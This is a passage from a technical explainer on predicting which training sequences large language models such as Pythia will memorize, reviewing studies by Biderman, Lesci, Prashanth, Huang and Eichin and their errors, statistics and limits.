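Biderman and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the first version of the paper, posted in April 2023. They reported a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.918 for the 12B model's first checkpoint. In the published NeurIPS version, these two values are swapped, as are the precision and recall at the other five checkpoints in the table.

On the original figures, the first checkpoint would have missed only 82 of 1,000 memorized sequences, so a clean result would have been fairly strong evidence of safety. On the corrected figures, it misses 500, so a clean result is much weaker evidence. The first version of the paper therefore recommended training as large a model as possible for a small number of steps, while the published version recommends training a small model on as much of the data as the budget allows.

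Another table in the first version supported the original conclusion. It reported that 0.078% of early sequences were not memorized by the 12B model at the first checkpoint but were memorized by the end, compared with 1.26% for the dataset as a whole. A recall of 0.500 implies a share of about 0.6%, roughly eight times as high. The published version omits the table.

In the "Corrections" section of the NeurIPS text, Biderman and colleagues attribute the inflated recall to an error in the analysis code, and in the acknowledgements they thank three readers for identifying errors. They now conclude that neither smaller models nor partly trained checkpoints reliably predict which strings a large model will memorize, unless the engineer uses a sizable fraction of the full run's compute. The paper is still titled *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, although the result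 is now largely negative.

EleutherAI's web page for the Biderman and colleagues paper still carries the original abstract, which ranks checkpoints above smaller models as predictors. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 paper on the science of AI that Stella Biderman also led, repeats that claim in one passage. In another, it calls the forecasting method insufficient and treats which specific sequences a model will memorize as an open question. Eichin and colleagues have since reported earlier signals, on a small sample.

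### Why averages are easier to predict

Lesci and colleagues studied the same family of models and concluded that memorization in larger models can be predicted from smaller ones. They predicted an average over many sequences, which is an easier task.

A numerical example shows how their difference-in-differences estimate works. Suppose the average log-probability of a batch rises from −5,000 just before the model trains on it to −4,900 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for text held out of training rises from −5,050 to −4,980. The batch gained 100 and the held-out text gained 70, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 30.

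This subtraction assumes that, without training on the batch, its average would also have risen by 70. This is called the parallel trends assumption. It requires the batch and the held-out text to improve at the same rate in the absence of that training, even if one is easier to predict at the start. The assumption would fail if, for example, the batch contained much more text that reappears in later training data. Random shuffling makes such a difference unlikely on average, and Lesci and colleagues also used the deduplicated Pythia models to limit the effect of copies. Neither step makes the assumption true of an individual sequence, and their causal claims are only about groups.

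The researchers sampled about 100 training sequences from each 1,000-step interval of training, plus 2,000 held-out sequences, and followed the models through their first pass over the data. For each model, they estimated how training on each interval's sequences affected the model's performance on them at each later checkpoint. They call the resulting grid of estimates a memorization profile.

The profiles had similar shapes across model sizes. Training on a group had its largest effect immediately afterwards. The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass, the most recent groups showed the strongest memorization. Lesci and colleagues found that the 12B model's profile could be predicted from models as small as 410M. The 70M and 160M models were less useful for prediction, possibly because their training was unstable, and the 70M model showed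 no lasting memorization.

The evidence for this agreement is a correlation, which compares the shapes of two profiles but doesn't measure the difference in their overall level. Since larger models memorize more strongly, a developer would still have to estimate how far to scale up the smaller model's profile. All the Pythia models share the same data order and the same shape of learning-rate schedule, which Lesci and colleagues identify as major influences on memorization. Their result supports forecasts between models trained in the same way, but doesn't show that a small model trained on a different schedule would work as well.

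An average can be stable even when forecasts for individual sequences are poor. If the deduplicated 12B model memorizes at most about 1.6% of its data, a group of 100 sequences contains only one or two memorized ones, too few to change the group's average much.

Averaging also removes differences between sequences. Suppose that the effect of training on a sequence is the sum of a group effect, which is the same in a small and a large model, and an individual effect that is independent in each. With variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between the two models for averages over *n* sequences is

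$$\rho_n=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/n}$$

If $\sigma_b^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 25, the correlation is about 0.04 for single sequences and 0.8 for averages over 100. In practice, the individual effects are not independent, as the high precision of small models shows, so forecasts for single sequences are better than in this example. A small model's profile can still help an engineer decide when in the run to place sensitive text, but it can't show whether the large model will reproduce a particular medical record.

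## Forecasting from the text itself and from early training signals

A smaller model or an early checkpoint misses much of what a large model memorizes, but engineers can also use other evidence. Before training, they can measure how often a passage occurs in the data and how predictable its wording is. During the first few percent of the run, the model's loss on a passage gives some indication of whether the finished model will reproduce it.

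### Three kinds of memorized text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that are 32-extractable from the deduplicated Pythia models into three categories:

- Recitation covers text with at least six copies in the training data. One example is a Bible verse about who will inherit the kingdom of God, which has 175 copies.
- Reconstruction covers text that repeats a phrase or counts upwards, such as a run of numbers from 181 to 202. A model can continue it without having stored it.
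- Recollection covers everything else, which means rare text that follows neither template. One example is a passage from the Gospel of Luke, in a wording with four copies.

The cutoff is six copies because, at that cutoff, perplexity best separates the text the 12B model memorized from the text it didn't. For heavily duplicated text, perplexity hardly separates the two. Cutoffs of one or ten copies generally worked no better.

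| Model | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Recollected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

Recollection grows fastest with model size, about 13.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 4.3-fold for recitation and 1.8-fold for reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues put recollection's share at 4.49% for the 70M model and 11.34% for the 12B model, but the counts printed beside the 12B percentage give 13.3%. This error affects their claim that reconstruction rises suddenly over the last seventh of the 12B model's training, which they suggest happened because the model had learned to handle more complex templates. By the counts, reconstruction stays at about 3% over that period.

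The paper also describes memorization as growing more slowly than linearly over training, but its totals grow faster than linearly for most of the run. Over successive intervals of about 14% of training, the 12B model added 195,000 memorized sequences, then 226,000, 267,000, 344,000 and 368,000, before slowing to 307,000 in the last interval. Repetition may explain some of the acceleration, since the model starts a second pass over its data about 69% of the way through training. Recited text makes up more than four fifths of the growth.

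Huang and colleagues doubt that apparent recollection is really memorization of rare text. They sorted by hand the rare sequences that Pythia 6.9B could recite, which made up about 6% of the memorized text in their sample. Just over half were templates whose variable part was usually in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of other text with different spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% were numbered or repeating patterns, and 8% combined frequent phrases. Some of these sequences had more copies than an exact search could find. The model could already produce others, or nearly produce them, at a checkpoint saved before it trained on them. The examples of recollection that Prashanth and colleagues print fit this account, since many are legal or religious passages that circulate in slightly different versions. The recollection counts therefore probably overstate the risk to a private record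 that resembles nothing else in the data.

### What an engineer can measure before training

Prashanth and colleagues then tried to predict which sequences a model had memorized. Most of their features depend only on the data, so an engineer can compute them before training starts. These are how many exact and near duplicates the sequence has, how common its tokens are, whether it follows a template, and how much a standard compression method shrinks it.

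They fitted a separate logistic regression for each category. For a sequence with features *x* in category *c*, the predicted probability of memorization is

$$P(\text{memorized}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c\cdot x+b_c)}}$$

where the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ differ between categories. This three-part model was more accurate than a single regression for all sequences, and its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. It also beat a three-part model that split the data at the best cutoffs an automatic search could find. The exception was recollection, where its precision was low. That is the category that matters most for privacy, because a home address or a medical record will usually have few copies.

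Another feature, perplexity, is computed with the trained model. Low perplexity on the continuation was strongly associated with memorization in all three categories. However, an engineer who can compute it already has the finished model and could test directly whether it reproduces the sequence. Perplexity from a smaller model might work instead, but the paper reports no such test, so its results don't show how well the data alone would predict memorization.

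Including perplexity in the regression also changes how to read the other weights. Extra copies made rare text more likely to be memorized, but above five copies the count hardly mattered. Further copies can still increase memorization, because repetition lowers a passage's perplexity, which the regression already accounts for. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) found that in 3-billion-parameter models trained on repeated book excerpts, extraction kept rising up to 128 repetitions, though with diminishing returns under ordinary training.

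The evidence on compressibility agrees with the evidence on templates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a 2025 finding that memorization scores vary linearly with the entropy of the text, and that simpler text is easier to memorize. Simpler text is also easier to guess, so part of this relationship may not reflect memorization.

### The same passage at different checkpoints

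Features of the text alone can't predict whether a model will memorize a sequence, because the state of the model matters too. Huang and colleagues ran their inserted-passage experiment starting from Pythia checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. For a given model size, they kept the learning rate and the number of exposures equal, so the runs differed mainly in how good the model had already become. Models started from later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of the passages.

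The 2.8B model also reproduced longer stretches after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40. This comparison is less controlled because the larger model trained on batches of 40 sequences and the smaller one on batches of 128, and smaller batches led to more memorization in the single-exposure test.

A better model probably has less to store when it memorizes a passage, because it can already predict more of the tokens. In the 160M models, a control trained without the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had apparently memorized. An early trial may therefore understate the risk for text that comes late in the run. But the risk may not rise steadily. *Position*, the 2026 paper on the science of AI, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, and suggests that spare capacity, language skill and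 competition from other data all contribute.

### How a single update changes the loss

Eichin and colleagues looked for the cause in individual updates. The effect of an update on the loss for a passage depends on how strongly that loss reacts to changes in the parameters (sensitivity), how far the update moves them (size), and whether it moves them in a direction that helps or hurts the passage (alignment). For a passage *x* and one part ρ of the update, such as the part due to a single training sequence, the change in loss is

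$$\mathcal{I}^{\rho}(x)=-\,\|\Phi(x)\|\;\|u^{\rho}\|\;\cos\!\big(\Phi(x),u^{\rho}\big)$$

Here Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on *x*, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones, and $u^{\rho}$ is the step that this part of the update subtracts from the parameters. The cosine is the alignment, which runs from −1 to 1. This part of the update lowers the loss when the alignment is positive and raises it when the alignment is negative. The effects of all the parts add up to the total change in loss.

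Suppose the sensitivity is 2 and training on the passage produces a step of size 0.1 with an alignment of 0.3. The loss on the passage then falls by 0.06. If steps of the same size from other text have an alignment of −0.01, each raises that loss by 0.002, so 30 of them undo the gain unless the model trains on the passage again.

Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters. For each model they took 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected ones, and two control groups of 32 that the finished model could not recite, one with more than five copies and one with five or fewer. At each checkpoint they built a batch from the end of the training data, added the chosen sequences and simulated one update, rather than tracing the updates that actually took place. They left out momentum, the part of an update that carries over from earlier steps, because Pythia's checkpoints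 don't include the optimizer state.

In the 1B model, the alignment of recited sequences with their own updates was 0.3 to 0.4 for most of training, compared with about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for the controls. A single exposure to memorized text thus moves the model unusually directly towards predicting that text correctly.

Other training data affects the two kinds of memorized text differently. From step 256 onwards, updates from other text worked against the recited sequences, increasingly so as training went on. So did weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Both effects were strongest in the lower layers. For recollected sequences, the alignment with other data stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training data keeps overwriting duplicated text, which survives only because further copies restore it, whereas rare memorized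 text is stored where other data has little effect. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports results consistent with this. A model learned and forgot a repeated passage in cycles, and in a simplified network, forgetting grew with the number of steps on other text and with that text's similarity to the passage.

Selection explains part of the contrast. If other data had overwritten a rare sequence, that sequence would not have been extractable at the end and could not have entered the recollected group. The duplicated controls also stayed near zero, which suggests that duplication alone doesn't expose text to overwriting, because the model must first have memorized it.

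Overwriting was weaker in larger models, which supports the claim by Tirumala et al. that larger models forget less and offers a reason for it. The two studies conflict less clearly on whether larger models memorize faster, because they did not follow comparable text. Tirumala et al. scored every model on the same training set, whereas Eichin and colleagues drew each model's sequences from the list of what that model had memorized. A larger model's list includes harder text that smaller models never memorize, which could hide an advantage in speed.

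As a causal check, Eichin and colleagues zeroed the parameters that contributed most to memorization. In the 1B model, the influences up to step 2,000 were enough to identify these parameters. Zeroing 0.02% of the non-embedding parameters left almost none of the 64 memorized sequences extractable, with little damage to the controls. The text may not have been fully erased, however. When Huang and colleagues tested other removal methods, slightly altered prompts recovered 10 to 15 more tokens on average than the original prompts.

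### Predictions at step 10,000

In the 1B model, the average loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost twice the share for the controls.

For rare text, memory of the sequence itself can explain little of this early gap. By step 1,000 the model had trained on about a million sequences, or 1% of its deduplicated data. If the order was random, a sequence with five copies had about a 5% chance of having appeared by then. The loss was low because the wording was easy to predict, perhaps with help from similar passages. The low loss is still useful for forecasting, since the model goes on to memorize predictable text, but it does not show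 that memorization happens this early.

Eichin and colleagues then fitted a simple linear classifier to the 128 sequences at each checkpoint, and tested it on sequences held out from the fitting. Until step 256 it was right about 67 to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the results were:

| Model | Loss alone | Loss plus sensitivity, size and alignment |
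|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.3% | 88.3% |

In the 1B model, the combined classifier peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000, while the features other than loss reached only 75.0%. Loss alone works less well in the larger model because a larger model also predicts the unmemorized text well.

The improvement in the 1B model amounts to 116 correct answers instead of 108. With so few sequences, the 90.6% could plausibly be anything from about 84 to 95%. Eichin and colleagues call the classifier a proof of concept, and three features of the test make it easier than a real forecast:

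- They filtered out code, templates and text with many digits. Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia models memorize a larger share of code than of ordinary prose in every category.
- The controls all came from the end of the training data, while the memorized sequences could come from anywhere in it. By step 40,000 the model had trained on some of the memorized sequences but probably few of the controls, which would widen the gap in loss.
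- Fitting the classifier required knowing which sequences the finished model recites. A developer partway through a run would have to borrow a classifier from another model, and Eichin and colleagues report no test of that.

### From a balanced sample to a whole corpus

Half of the 128 sequences were memorized. In a real corpus the share is closer to 1%: Huang and colleagues found about 9,000 memorized sequences in a random million for Pythia 6.9B. Suppose the classifier wrongly clears 9.4% of memorized sequences and wrongly flags 9.4% of the others. The share of flagged sequences that the model really memorizes is then

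$$\frac{0.01\times0.906}{0.01\times0.906+0.99\times0.094}\approx0.09$$

Out of 100,000 sequences, the classifier would correctly flag 906 of the 1,000 memorized ones and wrongly flag 9,306 others. Even at the peak accuracy of 96.1%, only about a fifth of the sequences it flagged would be memorized.

An engineer who mainly wants to avoid misses might accept that. The risk would fall from 1% to about 0.1% among the sequences the classifier clears, whereas a clean result from the fully trained 1.4B model cuts the 12B model's risk by only a little more than half. But this calculation assumes equal error rates on memorized and unmemorized sequences, and Eichin and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If most of the errors were misses, the screen would be much less safe. They also acknowledge that computing the alignment features for a whole training set is infeasible. The loss alone takes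 far less compute, since it requires one forward pass and no gradients.

The labels are uncertain too. Eichin and colleagues could not confirm that 10 to 20% of the listed sequences were extractable. At that rate, between 6 and 13 of the 64 memorized examples would be unconfirmed, which is about as many as the eight extra correct answers that one classifier gave over the other for the 1B model.

A different definition of memorization can change the result by more than that. Von Arx and Dieudonné trained two matched models on the same books, one in the usual left-to-right order and the other mostly to fill in a missing middle from the text on both sides. They first counted a 32-token passage as extractable if the model gave the exact wording a probability of at least 0.1%. By that test, the left-to-right model had memorized more passages, 3,279 against 2,230. When they measured how much the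 generated text overlapped with the original, the fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher. Prompts from the start of an excerpt also recovered significantly more than prompts from random points inside it.
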